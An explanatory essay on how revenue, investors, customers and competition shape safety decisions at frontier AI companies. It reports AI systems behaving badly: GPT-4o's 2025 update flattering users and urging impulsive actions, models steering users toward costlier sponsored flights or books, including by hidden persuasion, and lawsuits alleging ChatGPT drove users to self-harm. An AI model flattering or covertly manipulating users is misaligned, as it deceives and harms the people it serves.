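# Commercial incentives and safety decisions at AI companies

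## What do AI companies promise about safety, and how do they earn their money?

A handful of companies, known in the field as frontier developers, train the most capable general-purpose AI models. OpenAI makes ChatGPT and Anthropic makes Claude. Google DeepMind develops Gemini for its parent company, Alphabet. Meta builds models for Facebook, Instagram and WhatsApp. xAI, which makes Grok, now belongs to the rocket company SpaceX, according to Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic files for IPO*. Each developer has stated safety values, which are what it has said publicly, in charters, policies and executives' statements, about how it will weigh safety against speed and profit.

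AI companies that make safety promises also sell to customers, raise money from investors and pay staff partly in shares. If a safety test delays a model's release by two months, the company loses revenue and may lose customers to a rival. Whether it keeps its promises depends partly on what it promised and how badly it needs the money.

### What each company has promised

OpenAI began in 2015 as a nonprofit. In its 2018 Charter, it gave its mission as ensuring that artificial general intelligence (AGI) benefits all of humanity. It defined AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work" and said its "primary fiduciary duty is to humanity". OpenAI also promised that if another project that shared its values and took safety seriously came close to building AGI first, it would stop competing and help that project. It gave a better-than-even chance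 of the other project succeeding within two years as a typical trigger. OpenAI expected to need "substantial resources" and promised to minimize the conflicts of interest that might come with them.

The wording has since changed. The programmer Simon Willison collected the mission statements in OpenAI's tax filings. In the 2016 version, the organization aimed to benefit humanity "unconstrained by a need to generate financial return". A later version referred to AI that "safely" benefits humanity. Alnoor Ebrahim, a professor of management at Tufts University, noticed that OpenAI had dropped "safely" from its filing for 2024. The current mission, as quoted by Gioino (2026) in Fortune, is to "ensure that artificial general intelligence benefits all of humanity". Critics made much of the missing word, perhaps too much, because the mission sentence in the 2018 Charter did not include it either.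 The Charter put its safety commitments in separate paragraphs.

Those paragraphs matter more, but it is unclear whether they still apply. Not For Private Gain's *An Open Letter* came from critics who opposed OpenAI's plan to loosen its nonprofit's control. Not For Private Gain's later comparison of the old and new structures appears to list the stop-and-assist promise, along with the rest of the Charter, among the terms that survived the 2025 restructuring. In April 2026 OpenAI published new principles. According to Demystify's *OpenAI Rewrote Its Charter for a World That Already Changed*, an unsigned blog post, they omit both the promise to stop competing and the duty to humanity. According to a news article that index.vn republished, where OpenAI had written "we commit", it now mostly offers suggestions to the whole industry.

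Anthropic, which former OpenAI staff founded in 2021, wrote its promise into its legal purpose. Its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the document a US company files before it sells shares to the public, states that purpose as developing and maintaining advanced AI responsibly for humanity's long-term benefit. Willison (2026) points to a 2021 certificate that referred to "cultural, social and technological improvement" instead of long-term benefit. Neither version includes a test that outsiders could use to judge whether Anthropic is fulfilling its purpose.

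Anthropic also has to explain why it builds a technology it calls dangerous. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, its chief executive, Amodei (2026), argued that not building AI deprives people of its benefits or leaves it to authoritarian powers, while building it too fast is reckless. Anthropic's "middle way" is to show that a careful developer can succeed commercially, so that rivals have to compete on safety as well, which he calls a race to the top. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) adds the premise that the size of the risk depends on the choices of those who build AI, so it matters who they are.

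On November 19, 2026, the day Anthropic's shares began trading, Amodei went further. NPR's *Anthropic says it will put humanity first. Will its IPO change that?* (2026) quotes him as saying the company would pace training and deployment, "taking as long as is necessary to have confidence that they are safe", and adding, "We will not bend to either business nor political pressure." This is a strong statement compared with the filing. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (2026), the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz concluded from the filing that Anthropic will bring in outside evaluators on its own but will slow down only if the whole industry does. The two positions may be compatible, since a company could hold back one unsafe model without slowing its research in general. But the pledge that Anthropic's shareholders and critics heard on listing day has no condition about rivals.

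The other three developers have promised less, or in narrower terms, and none has made a promise like OpenAI's old one to step aside. Google DeepMind describes its mission as building AI responsibly to benefit humanity. Google's AI Principles, rewritten in February 2025, commit the company to developing and deploying AI where the likely benefits substantially outweigh the foreseeable risks. The rewrite dropped the 2018 version's list of uses Google would not pursue, which included weapons. In its Frontier AI Framework of February 2025, Meta promised not to release a model it rated high risk for cyberattacks or for chemical and biological weapons, and to stop developing one it rated critical, until it had reduced the risk. xAI says its purpose is to understand the universe. Its main safety document, the Risk Management Framework of August 2025, covers malicious use and loss of control.

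### Which promises have legal force

Most of these statements are not contracts. Google printed its motto "Don't Be Evil" in its 2004 share prospectus, but the motto was not binding, according to the Associated Press in ABC News' *Anthropic promises to pursue humanity's benefit* (2026). A company's directors do have a fiduciary duty, which is a legal duty to put someone else's interests ahead of their own. In an ordinary company, this means in practice the shareholders' interests. Stavros Gadinis, a law professor at Berkeley, gave the Associated Press the example of Elon Musk's purchase of Twitter. Even if the directors had thought Musk was the wrong person to police a public forum, refusing his offer would have breached their duty because it was so far above their advisers' valuation.

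A public benefit corporation (PBC) is a for-profit company whose directors must by law balance three things: shareholders' returns, the interests of people the company affects, and a public purpose that the company names. If Twitter had been a PBC, its directors could have considered who the buyer was. Anthropic is a PBC, and a trust elects most of its board. OpenAI's business is also a PBC, controlled by a nonprofit, the OpenAI Foundation. The law does not specify how much weight directors must give each of the three, and experts the Associated Press consulted thought this left Anthropic wide leeway to decide how to measure its benefit to society.

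OpenAI's "fiduciary duty to humanity" was always less binding than the phrase suggests, because humanity cannot sue to enforce it. The nearest legal equivalent is the duty that the nonprofit's directors owe to its charitable purpose, which state attorneys general can enforce. *Fiduciary Duties, Public Benefit, and Profits* (Latsonas, 2026), which examines whether OpenAI can serve both humanity and shareholders, opens with the analogy of a vegan friend who lectures everyone for years, then orders a steak and explains that saving humanity does not require a vegan diet after all.

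### Where the money comes from

Anthropic sells mainly to businesses, and its main product is coding tools. Its revenue was $17 billion in the third quarter of 2026, up from $1.4 billion a year earlier, according to Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic’s growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter*. It made an operating loss of $567 million, after an operating profit of $974 million the quarter before. Its net loss was much larger, at $23.3 billion, but is a poor measure of the business because $21.9 billion of it was a noncash charge, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic CEO Reaffirms AI Safety Pledge as Shares Begin Nasdaq Trading* (2026). The charge arose mostly because securities that convert into Anthropic shares had risen in value.

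OpenAI started with consumers, who pay for ChatGPT subscriptions, but its president said in November that businesses now supply most of its revenue. It has also sold advertising in ChatGPT since February 2026. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, had once called that idea "unsettling" and a last resort (Landymore, 2026, *OpenAI Is Sustaining Enormous Losses*). By August, the ads were bringing in money at a rate of $1 billion a year. Advertising is not in itself a safety question, but OpenAI adopted it despite its chief executive's publicly stated reluctance, at a time when the company was losing a great deal of money.

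TechSpot's *OpenAI made $13 billion in 2025 and lost $21 billion doing it* (2026) gives the yearly figures in its title. In the third quarter of 2026, revenue rose by nearly half to $10 billion, according to The Information's *OpenAI Revenue Jumps to $10 Billion in Third Quarter*, but the operating loss also grew, to $10.9 billion, according to Landymore. Dina's *OpenAI revenue hits $10bn a quarter as its adjusted losses widen* (2026) repeats the Wall Street Journal's description of the company as "far off from profitability". EconoTimes' *OpenAI’s Annualized Revenue Holds at About $50 Billion Through November* (2026) reports that annualized sales at the end of November were the same as two months earlier, and that quarterly performance was nearly 20% below OpenAI's own projections.

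Google DeepMind and Meta's AI teams belong to companies that advertising had already made very profitable. Alphabet and Meta each earned more than $60 billion in 2024, so they can pay for a failed or delayed model out of other income, which Anthropic and OpenAI cannot. xAI also has a parent with other businesses, and it receives income from a competing frontier developer. Augment's *Anthropic's S-1* reports that, according to SpaceX's share filing, Anthropic pays xAI $1.25 billion a month for computing power.

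### Why a developer needs outside capital

A developer pays to train a model before the model earns anything. The finished model sells for a limited time, since rivals bring out better or cheaper ones, and its successor usually costs more to train. Suppose a model costs $1 billion to train and earns $3 billion, after running costs, the following year. If the company spends $8 billion that year training the next model, it loses $5 billion, even though the first model earned more than it cost to train. As long as each model costs much more than the last, sales of the old one cannot pay for the new one, so the company needs outside funding.

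Computing power widens the gap because developers have to order it years ahead. Anthropic told investors that computing power on short-term contracts "currently costs significantly more" than under its long-term deals, and it blamed its third-quarter operating loss primarily on this. So it has signed long contracts. Its final prospectus shows $900.9 billion in committed infrastructure spending, according to EconoTimes, or about thirteen years of revenue at the third-quarter rate. Published totals for OpenAI differ. Altman spoke in November 2025 of about $1.4 trillion over eight years, while Radar Digital's *OpenAI expects to burn US$ 45 billion in cash in 2026* (2026) gives $750 billion of commitments through 2030. Even the smaller figure is fifteen years of revenue at November's pace. Both companies are counting on sales growing several times over, and a long delay to a major model would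 put that growth at risk.

Anthropic is under less financial pressure than the commitments suggest. Mowshowitz calculates that it had raised $141 billion before the listing and still had $131 billion of it, and that it took in more cash than it spent in the first half of 2026. The share sale then raised $81.3 billion, some of which went to existing shareholders, and a private placement raised another $26 billion. With that much money, the company can afford to hold back a model for a few months, but it is less clear whether it could afford to do so for a year.

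### Does commercial success serve safety?

The companies argue that commercial success helps them work on safety. They say safety researchers need access to the most capable models and a lot of computing power, and revenue pays for both. They also say success brings influence. OpenAI argued in its Charter that it had to be at the cutting edge because "policy and safety advocacy alone would be insufficient". OpenAI (2025) also told California's attorney general, in defending its change of structure, that the nonprofit would be a large shareholder, so a more valuable company would mean more money for charitable work.

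There is some evidence that a developer can influence its rivals. In his September essay, Amodei committed Anthropic to giving outside evaluators the kind of access employees have. Altman replied within a day or so that this was "a great idea, and we will do the same" (post reproduced in Reece, 2026, *Pacing the frontier*). This is about as direct as such evidence gets, but letting evaluators in costs a developer far less than withholding a model. Altman also agreed that the industry should slow down, but he didn't say when or by how much.

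The evidence on governments is more mixed. Governments listen to large companies, and Amodei has used that access to ask for regulation. But Anthropic also warned investors that its views on safety could bring "heightened scrutiny, political backlash, or disproportionate regulatory action" (Stanciuc, 2026, *Anthropic IPO filing warns of ‘political backlash’ over AI safety*).

Critics object that the commercial success that gives a company influence also makes it dependent on that success, and so less willing to restrain itself. Dubach argues in *Two Anthropics* that, under Anthropic's own theory, the company can raise rivals' standards only if it stays competitive at the very thing it calls dangerous. But rivals have less reason to copy Anthropic once it is taking their customers. He also doubts that the record proves much influence. OpenAI's and Google DeepMind's safety policies resemble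 Anthropic's, but similar companies under similar regulatory pressure might have adopted similar policies anyway. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, agrees with Amodei that commercial incentives can spur a race to the bottom, and notes that Amodei's company is winning that race.

Both sides could be right, because revenue can pay for safety research in ordinary years and still make it very hard for a company to stop in the one year when stopping matters. The size of a company's safety budget doesn't show whether it would stop in that year.

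### Three meanings of "aligned"

Safety often does not pay, because much of the harm from AI would be an externality, a cost that falls on people who are neither the company's owners nor its customers, as when a factory pollutes a river. If someone used an AI model to help make a biological weapon, most of the victims would never have bought anything from its developer, and the developer could lose at most what it is worth. Chakravorti (2026), in *Anthropic’s IPO filing spends 69,800 words on AI’s risks to investors*, complains of a similar gap in disclosure: securities law makes a company tell investors at length what could go wrong for them, but the filing contains little about what could go wrong for everyone else. Chakravorti wants a second prospectus for the public.

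When someone says that a business model is aligned with safety, they may mean one of three things, which the two-month delay illustrates. If customers would leave a developer whose model caused an accident, the delay may earn more than it costs, and the company is aligned by profit. If the delay loses money but a law, a contract or a board without a financial stake can force it, the company is aligned by obligation. If the managers could legally release the model and profit from it but wait anyway, the company is aligned by choice. Alignment by profit can disappear when the market changes, and alignment by choice can disappear when the managers change. Alignment by obligation lasts longer, provided that somebody is able and willing to enforce it.

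When the safe course is also the profitable one, all three kinds of company behave the same way, so an observer can tell them apart only when safety costs a company money. Amodei's pledge cost Anthropic nothing on the day he made it, when the shares had opened that morning 34% above their offer price, so it does not show which kind of company Anthropic is.

Even when a safety decision loses a company money, the company may not have put safety ahead of profit. It may give up a contract because it expects the publicity to win better ones later. A large enough fine also makes meeting an obligation the more profitable choice. The most telling cases are those where managers knew roughly what they would lose, no law required them to lose it, and a rival was ready to take the business. The public record probably favours companies, with too many cases of firms turning down revenue for safety and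 too few of firms skipping tests to meet launch dates, because firms can announce the former but have every reason to keep quiet about the latter.

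## Do customers pay for safer AI?

The profit motive can align AI only if customers will pay more for a safer model or leave a developer whose model causes trouble. Whether they do depends on who gets hurt when something goes wrong. A bank that puts an AI assistant on its website loses money when the assistant misquotes an interest rate, leaks account details or insults somebody, so it has good reason to pay for a model that does these things less often. It has little reason to pay extra for a model that refuses to help a stranger design a virus, because it would pay the whole of the higher price and be no safer from the virus than a competitor that bought the cheaper model.

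Many cases fall in between, because the person who pays for a model is often not the person who talks to it. A travel agency pays for the chatbot that travelers use. Free ChatGPT users pay nothing, while advertisers pay to reach them. The paying customer and the user may want different things even when no stranger is at risk.

### Private and social benefit

Suppose a safety measure costs $10 million and cuts the chance of a $5 billion accident from 2% to 1%. On average, it saves society $50 million (1% of $5 billion), five times its cost. But if the company would bear a tenth of the harm, through lost sales, compensation and fines, the measure saves it only $5 million on average. That is less than the measure costs, so a company that maximizes profit would skip it.

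This can happen even if the managers are careful and know the odds exactly, because doing nothing can still be more profitable. The company would break even on the measure only if it bore a fifth of the harm. If it bears a tenth, it will buy only measures that save society at least ten dollars for each dollar spent.

The company's share of the harm depends on the type of accident. If a chatbot produces something embarrassing but mostly harmless, the company may lose more in reputation than everyone else loses combined, and it may then spend more on prevention than is best for society. But a company can't lose more than it is worth, so its share of the harm shrinks for very large accidents, and the profit motive to prevent them is weakest. A developer worth $100 billion that caused $10 trillion of damage would bear at most 1% of it.

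In practice, managers don't know the odds. If one estimate of the risk is 2% and another is 0.2%, a company that wants to launch has a reason to believe the lower one. At 0.2%, even a measure that eliminated the risk would save society only $10 million and would no longer look like a bargain for anyone.

### Tsoy's model of a developer and its clients

Developers sell much of their output to businesses that build products on their models, so it matters what those businesses want. *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (Tsoy, 2026) calculates how much each side would spend on safety if it were motivated only by profit. It models one provider that trains the AI and several competing client firms that use it. In Tsoy's example, the clients are travel agencies with AI chatbots. If a chatbot gave a traveler unqualified legal advice about canceling a booking, the agency's reputation would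 suffer.

Each side maximizes its own profit:

Provider's profit = access fees from all clients − cost of running the model − provider's safety spending

Client's profit = sales − production costs − accident costs − access fee − client's safety spending

Tsoy assumes that the public and regulators blame the client, here a travel agency, for accidents and not the company that trained the model, so accident costs appear only in the client's equation. The provider still has a reason to care about safety, because a safer model is worth more to its clients and it can charge them more for access.

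The participants move in this order:

1. The provider decides how much to spend on making the model safer.
2. The provider bargains with each client separately over the access fee.
3. Each client decides how much to spend on further safety training for its own purposes.
4. The clients decide how much to produce, and compete for consumers.

Everyone looks ahead, so Tsoy solves the game backwards from the last step. The link between safety and profit is the client's cost for each unit it sells:

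c = a + b / (k + n^ρ)^β

In this formula, n is the amount of safety data the provider trains on, and k is the amount the client adds. The exponent ρ, between 0 and 1, measures how well the provider's general training carries over to the client's business. The constant a is the cost that would remain with a perfectly trained model, and b is the extra cost of accidents with almost no safety training. The exponent β sets how fast accidents become rarer as the data grows. Each further batch of data prevents fewer accidents than the last. Tsoy takes this pattern from research on how models improve with scale.

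Accidents add to the cost of every sale, so a travel agency with a safer chatbot is cheaper to run. It can sell more trips, some of which it takes from other agencies. The agency counts these trips as a gain, but they only move money from one agency to another, so the agencies would spend less on safety if they set their budgets together. Competition among clients therefore pushes their safety spending above the level that would maximize the combined profit of the clients and the provider.

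For illustration, if β is 1 and the agencies' products are moderately similar (0.5 on a scale from 0 for unrelated to 1 for identical), Tsoy's formulas imply that two agencies would each aim for a safety level about 15% above the one that maximizes their joint profit. With five agencies, the excess is about 53%. But each of the five sells less than each of the two did, so it has fewer sales over which to spread the cost of safety training, and it aims for a safety level about 17% lower. More competition can therefore push firms' safety spending further above the level that maximizes joint profit while still making each product less safe.

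The provider may make up the difference. Each round of training it does improves every client's product, so the return on training grows with the number of clients. With enough clients, the provider may do so much that the clients do nothing.

Yet the provider can also spend too little, because it pays for safety before it bargains with clients, and each client can then hold out for part of the benefit. Suppose bargaining gives the provider half of what each client gains. With a flat subscription fee and ρ at 0.5, the provider does only about a quarter of the safety training that would maximize the whole industry's profit, as long as the clients also do some of their own. It does even less if it charges by usage, which raises the client's cost of every sale. The clients as a group would be willing to pay the provider to do more, but each signs its own contract and doesn't pay for the benefit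 to the others.

Having more providers might not make AI safer. Tsoy argues that if switching is costly for clients, a rival provider strengthens their bargaining position, which lowers fees but does not change the level of safety.

The model covers lower-impact errors, such as toxic output and bad advice, that become steadily rarer with more training, and it excludes catastrophic risk. Its main measure of welfare also leaves out the direct harm that accidents do to consumers, so "too much" safety spending here only means more than the market's participants would want. The model has no release date either, so a client or provider can buy more safety without launching later, which leaves out the main drawback of delaying a release. The results are a reasonable guide to a travel agency's chatbot, but they don't apply to the $5 billion accident, where most of the victims are outside the market.

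### What business buyers seem to pay for

On this reasoning, businesses should pay for the safety that protects them. Anthropic is a natural test case because it has built its reputation on safety. Its revenue grew about twelvefold in a year and is now well above OpenAI's, so a reputation for caution has at least not kept a developer from selling a great deal.

Revenue figures don't show why customers bought. Companies might have bought Anthropic's coding tools from a developer with no safety policy if the tools wrote the best code. The desire for safety is also hard to separate in principle from the desire for quality, because a coding agent that doesn't delete a customer's database is both safer and better. Clearer evidence would come from buyers who chose a safer model even though it was weaker or more expensive, but total sales don't show how often that happens. Suppliers' statements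 that their customers value trust are even weaker evidence. Even independent surveys can be ambiguous, because a company that ranks security among its top priorities may well mean the security of its own data.

Some buyers want a model that protects other people less. The Pentagon wanted fewer restrictions on the use of Claude, which led to a dispute with Anthropic. A more ordinary example is a business that builds an app on a model and gives the model standing instructions that the app's users don't see. *Just Ask for a Table* (2026) describes an earlier experiment on 23 frontier models, in which researchers acting as such a business gently steered the models toward a sponsored flight that cost about twice as much as the alternative. Most of the models recommended the sponsored flight.

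In Tsoy's example, the travel agency pays to stop its chatbot from giving bad advice because the advice costs it money. Here the agency makes money from the bad advice, so a developer that trained its models to refuse such instructions would please travelers but annoy its customers, the agencies.

*Just Ask for a Table* also tested short requests that users can add to a conversation to avoid sponsored recommendations. The best request cut the rate of these recommendations by a factor of 47 across ten open-source models, and the rate fell to zero in two OpenAI models. The models could evidently compare flights fairly when asked, but travelers who don't suspect the chatbot of favoring sponsors have no reason to ask.

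### The GPT-4o flattery episode

Users of a consumer product such as ChatGPT are often also its customers, so the company may earn more by serving them well. But following users' preferences can lead a company to release a worse model, as OpenAI did in April 2025.

The update was to GPT-4o, a model that ChatGPT ran on at the time. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the new version tried to please users by praising them, validating their doubts, fueling their anger and urging them toward impulsive actions. Researchers call this sycophancy. OpenAI acknowledged that it could raise safety concerns about mental health, emotional over-reliance and risky behavior.

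The cause was how OpenAI trained the update. In reinforcement learning, the model writes answers, a set of reward signals scores them, and training makes high-scoring answers more likely. The model's final behavior therefore depends on which signals are used and how they are weighted. For this update, OpenAI added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. It had reason to expect this to help, because a thumbs-down usually means something went wrong, but people also tend to reward answers that agree with them. OpenAI's early assessment was that the new signal, together with changes to how the model used memory and recent data, had weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. Each change had looked beneficial when OpenAI tested it alone.

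OpenAI's automated tests of the finished update mostly looked good, though none of its pre-launch tests measured sycophancy. The safety tests that could block a launch dealt mostly with malicious users. OpenAI also ran an A/B test, giving the new version to a small number of users and comparing their reactions with everyone else's. Those users seemed to like it. The only warning came from some of the expert testers who talk with each model before release, who reported that this one "felt" slightly off. OpenAI launched the update anyway because of the positive signals from users, and later called this "the wrong call".

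OpenAI completed the release on Friday, April 25. By Sunday it could see that the model was misbehaving, and that night it changed the model's standing instructions to limit the damage. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about a day.

In OpenAI's A/B test, the users who took part preferred the model that was worse for them, and an A/B test is about as direct a measure of consumer demand as a company can get. Part of the problem was that OpenAI measured their reactions over a short time. In its first statement, reproduced in *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025) on the company's user forum, OpenAI said it had "focused too much on short-term feedback" and had not considered how people's use of ChatGPT changes over time. Many people may enjoy flattery at first and then tire of it. If so, a company that measured satisfaction over months would have a commercial reason to avoid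 flattery. That would not help users who never tire of it, and they may be the ones most at risk.

OpenAI then promised to treat problems with a model's behavior, including deception and personality, as reasons to block a launch, even when A/B tests look good. It added sycophancy to its pre-launch tests, said it would give more weight to its expert testers, and planned an early trial for users who want to give feedback. The changes are sensible, and OpenAI was unusually open about a decision that made it look bad. It also corrected the mistake within days, though this was easy because the old version was still available. The episode doesn't show what OpenAI would do about a flattering model that kept people coming back for a year.

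### Advertising in ChatGPT

A user who pays a flat monthly fee brings in the same revenue however much they chat, but costs more to serve the more they chat. With advertising, each extra conversation is another chance to show an ad. A company that sells subscriptions also benefits from regular use, since people cancel what they don't use, but advertising gives a company a more direct reason to hold people's attention.

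OpenAI set limits on advertising before it showed any ads. In *Our approach to advertising and expanding access to ChatGPT* (January 2026), it promised that ads would not influence ChatGPT's answers, that they would be separate and clearly labeled, and that it would never sell users' data to advertisers. It said it put user trust ahead of revenue and did not optimize for time spent in ChatGPT. In the first tests, adults in the United States who used the free version or Go, an $8-a-month plan, would see ads below answers. OpenAI would not show ads to users who said they were under 18 or who it predicted were, and would not place ads near topics such as health, mental health or politics. It argued that ads would fund access for people who could not afford a subscription.

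Zoë Hitzig, a researcher who had worked on pricing and early safety policies at OpenAI, resigned in the week the tests began. She explained why in a New York Times essay, which DT Next reprinted as *OpenAI is making the mistakes Facebook made. I quit*. She is concerned that people have told ChatGPT about their illnesses, relationships and religious beliefs, partly because they thought it had no motive of its own. She expected the first ads to follow OpenAI's principles but doubted that later ones would, because the company was building "an economic engine that creates strong incentives to override its own rules". She does not think advertising is wrong in itself, and she accepts that it can keep AI from becoming a product for the wealthy.

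She cites Facebook as a precedent, which promised its early users control over their data and a vote on policy changes, then gradually gave up both under pressure from a business that rewarded engagement. She also cites reports that OpenAI already optimized for the number of daily ChatGPT users, probably by making the model more flattering. Optimizing for daily users would not strictly contradict the promise about time spent, since a company can try to bring people back every day without trying to keep them longer. But it would still reward the flattery that OpenAI had rolled back in April 2025.

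#### How much a chatbot could sell

An experiment at Princeton suggests what OpenAI would gain by breaking its promise about answers. In *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations*, Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro (2026) had 2,012 frequent eBook readers choose a book to keep from a real catalog. The researchers had secretly designated a random fifth of the books as "sponsored", so a reader who chose blindly would take a sponsored one about 20% of the time. Some participants used an ordinary search engine, and others talked to a chatbot that ran on one of five frontier models, including ones from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google.

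| How the shop promoted sponsored books | Participants who chose a sponsored book | Accuracy in spotting promoted books |
|---|---|---|
| Search engine ranked them near the top | 22.4% | 2.9% |
| Chatbot listed them first and described them neutrally | 26.8% | 3.6% |
| Chatbot had instructions to persuade | 61.2% | 17.9% |
| Chatbot persuaded, with a warning and "Sponsored" labels | 55.5% | 35.1% |
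| Chatbot persuaded and hid that it was doing so | 40.7% | 9.5% |

Placing sponsored books first made little difference, and the gap between the chatbot and the search engine was not statistically significant. Sales rose sharply only when the chatbot tried to persuade people to buy the books. Labels hardly helped, since the small drop from 61.2% to 55.5% could have been due to chance. All five models were about equally persuasive. OpenAI currently puts labeled ads below the answer, which is much closer to placement than to persuasion, so the experiment is not evidence that these ads manipulate anyone. It does suggest that a company could sell far more by letting ads into the answers, which OpenAI has promised not to do.

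Customers might not punish a company whose chatbot steered them toward sponsored products. In an experiment by Salvi and colleagues, participants picked a free eBook using either a chatbot or a search engine, and those who used a chatbot were more satisfied. They could then keep their book or swap it for a dollar. When the researchers revealed which books were sponsored and offered the choice again, the share who kept their book fell by only about five percentage points in the groups that had faced persuasion. The stakes were low, though, and people might react more strongly if a chatbot had steered them into an expensive loan.

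#### What has happened to the limits

OpenAI's *A milestone in expanding access to AI* (2026) reported in August that advertising was bringing in $1 billion a year, which is only about 2% of the company's annualized revenue. The number of advertisers then rose from 20,000 to more than 100,000 by late October, according to The Information's *OpenAI Expands ChatGPT Ads to 26 More Countries*. OpenAI's *ChatGPT Ads expands to 26 new countries* gives the total number of countries with ads as 89.

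OpenAI still promises that ads do not influence ChatGPT's answers, but it has changed some of its other limits on advertising. In January it planned to put ads at the bottom of answers. By October it had added a larger visual format, and an example in OpenAI's *Building advertising for the way people use AI* (2026) shows these ads while ChatGPT generates an image. In January it also ruled out ads near health topics in general. The November version of OpenAI's *Ad policies* (2026) instead bars ads from conversations about a sensitive health condition or serious mental distress, which appears to be narrower. It also allows American advertisers approved case by case to promote dietary supplements, cosmetic procedures, health insurance and personal loans.

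Other parts of the November rules are stricter, or at least more specific. OpenAI now bars ads from conversations in which a user shows unhealthy emotional dependence on ChatGPT, or is dealing with grief, loneliness or serious financial hardship. It still refuses ads for gambling, alcohol, dating apps and debt settlement. So Hitzig's prediction has come true only in minor ways so far. But OpenAI has been under little pressure to loosen the rules, because it could have given up advertising and lost very little. The pressure would be greater if ads supplied a fifth of its revenue.

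Advertisers pay for one kind of safety. They don't want their brands next to gore, fraud or hate speech, and OpenAI keeps ads out of a long list of "brand unsafe" conversations. This protects advertisers and spares a person in a suicidal crisis from seeing an ad, but it doesn't change what the chatbot tells that person. OpenAI has to recognize such conversations to keep ads out of them, so it has at least some means of noticing when a user is vulnerable.

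Outsiders cannot easily check whether a company follows its most important published rule, that ads must not influence answers, because an answer that leans slightly toward an advertiser looks like any other. Salvi and colleagues note that auditing such a system is hard without access to its objectives and logs. NYU Stern's *OpenAI’s New Business Model* proposes regular independent audits and a strict separation between the staff who optimize ads and those who shape the model's behavior. Hitzig would go further and give an independent board binding authority over the use of conversations for advertising. She would also consider adding a surcharge for business customers to pay for free users, as American phone companies pay into a fund for rural service.

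In May 2025, Google began showing desktop users ads in AI Overviews, the AI summaries in its search results. *Generative AI Advertising as a Problem of Trustworthy Commercial Intervention* (2026) found no official documentation, as of May 2026, of paid ads inside Google's Gemini app or xAI's Grok. Anthropic says it will never run ads on Claude. It gives up less revenue this way than OpenAI would, because Claude has far fewer users. OpenAI lets people avoid ads if they buy one of its more expensive subscriptions or, as it explained when its ad tests began, stay on the free version and accept fewer messages a day.

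### Lawsuits over harm to young users

Meta has depended on advertising for much longer than OpenAI. In August 2026, it settled a case with state attorneys general over harm to teenagers from its social media services, not its AI models. On October 14, the attorneys general of Arizona, Arkansas, Idaho, Iowa, Kansas, Montana, Nebraska and West Virginia sued OpenAI. *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026) reports that many of their accusations resemble those Meta had just settled. The states filed separately, but they share lawyers and their complaints contain long identical passages.

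Private plaintiffs filed five more complaints around the same time. Three came from Tech Justice Law (2026), an organization that represents people who say technology companies have harmed them. One of the three concerns the death of a 15-year-old, and the organization accuses OpenAI of negligence. KQED's *Families Suing OpenAI Over Deaths Take Their Fight to a San Francisco Courtroom* describes earlier suits by other families, who allege that ChatGPT drove people to harm themselves and, in some cases, to suicide. At the start of December these cases were before a San Francisco court, and it was still uncertain whether OpenAI could be held legally responsible. The complaints are the plaintiffs' account, and a settlement like Meta's would not establish whether they are true.

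The people in these cases were ChatGPT users, not distant strangers whom no customer would pay to protect. Customers' choices may still be a weak safeguard, because a person in a crisis is in no position to compare products, and parents may never see what a chatbot tells their child. Unharmed users have not left in visible numbers either. In *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, its statement on the flattery episode, OpenAI said ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users in April 2025. It counted more than 1.2 billion in October 2026, a week after the states sued. The total might have grown faster without the bad publicity, but a company that looked only at its user numbers would see little reason to change. Damages could give it a reason by raising the share of the harm that it bears. In the example of the $10 million measure, that share would have to double, from a tenth to a fifth, for the company to break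 even.

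## What does competition do to safety decisions?

A developer that delays a model by two months loses some sales, and it loses more if a rival releases a comparable model in the meantime. How much a developer loses by being careful therefore depends on how careful its rivals are. If each developer cuts its testing a little because it expects the others to, all of them can end up less careful than any of them wanted to be, which is known as a race to the bottom.

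### A race with one winner

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) uses a simple mathematical model to study how competition affects safety. Several teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability, c, drawn at random between 0 and a maximum, µ. Each then chooses a level of safety, s, from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (complete safety). A team's score is c − s, and the team with the highest score wins. The winner's AI works with probability s and causes a disaster with probability 1 − s. These probabilities depend only on the winner's safety level, because the other teams never finish their AIs.

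| Outcome | Payoff to a team |
|---|---|
| It wins and its AI works | 1 |
| A rival wins and the rival's AI works | 1 − e |
| The winner, whoever it is, causes a disaster | 0 |

Enmity, e, ranges from 0, where a team doesn't care who wins, to 1, where a rival's success is as bad for it as a disaster. For companies, e may be easier to understand as how much they lose by coming second. The maximum capability, µ, measures how much skill matters compared with risk-taking, so a team gains little by cutting safety when µ is high.

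Armstrong and colleagues look for the Nash equilibrium, where no team can do better by changing only its own choice. If nobody knows any team's capability, not even their own, each of n teams chooses

s = µ / (e × n)

or complete safety if that comes to 1 or more.

Suppose two teams both start at a safety level of 0.9, with µ and e both equal to 1. If one team cuts its safety by 0.01, its chance of winning rises by about one percentage point. Winning is worth 0.9 to it, so its expected payoff rises by about 0.009. Its AI is also one percentage point more likely to cause a disaster, but this only matters in the half of cases where it would have won anyway, so the added risk lowers its expected payoff by about 0.005. The team gains overall from the cut, and the other team has the same incentive. The gain and loss balance only when both teams have fallen to 0.5, where the chance of disaster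 is 50%. Each team's expected payoff is then 0.25, half of what it would be if both had kept to complete safety.

In this model, the level of safety teams choose depends on how much they know. A team that knows only its own capability, x, chooses a safety level of s = x / (en − e + 1), so the weakest teams take the biggest risks. If every team knows everything, the most capable team always wins, but its safety level can be no higher than its lead over the second team divided by e. If it were any more careful, the second team would find it worthwhile to cut its own safety and overtake.

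The formulas give these chances of disaster:

| Case | Nobody knows any capability | Each team knows its own | Everyone knows everything |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two teams, e = 1, µ = 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| Five teams, e = 1, µ = 1 | 80% | 83% | 83% |
| Two teams, e = 0.5, µ = 1 | 0% | 56% | 42% |
| Two teams, e = 1, µ = 2 | 0% | 33% | 42% |

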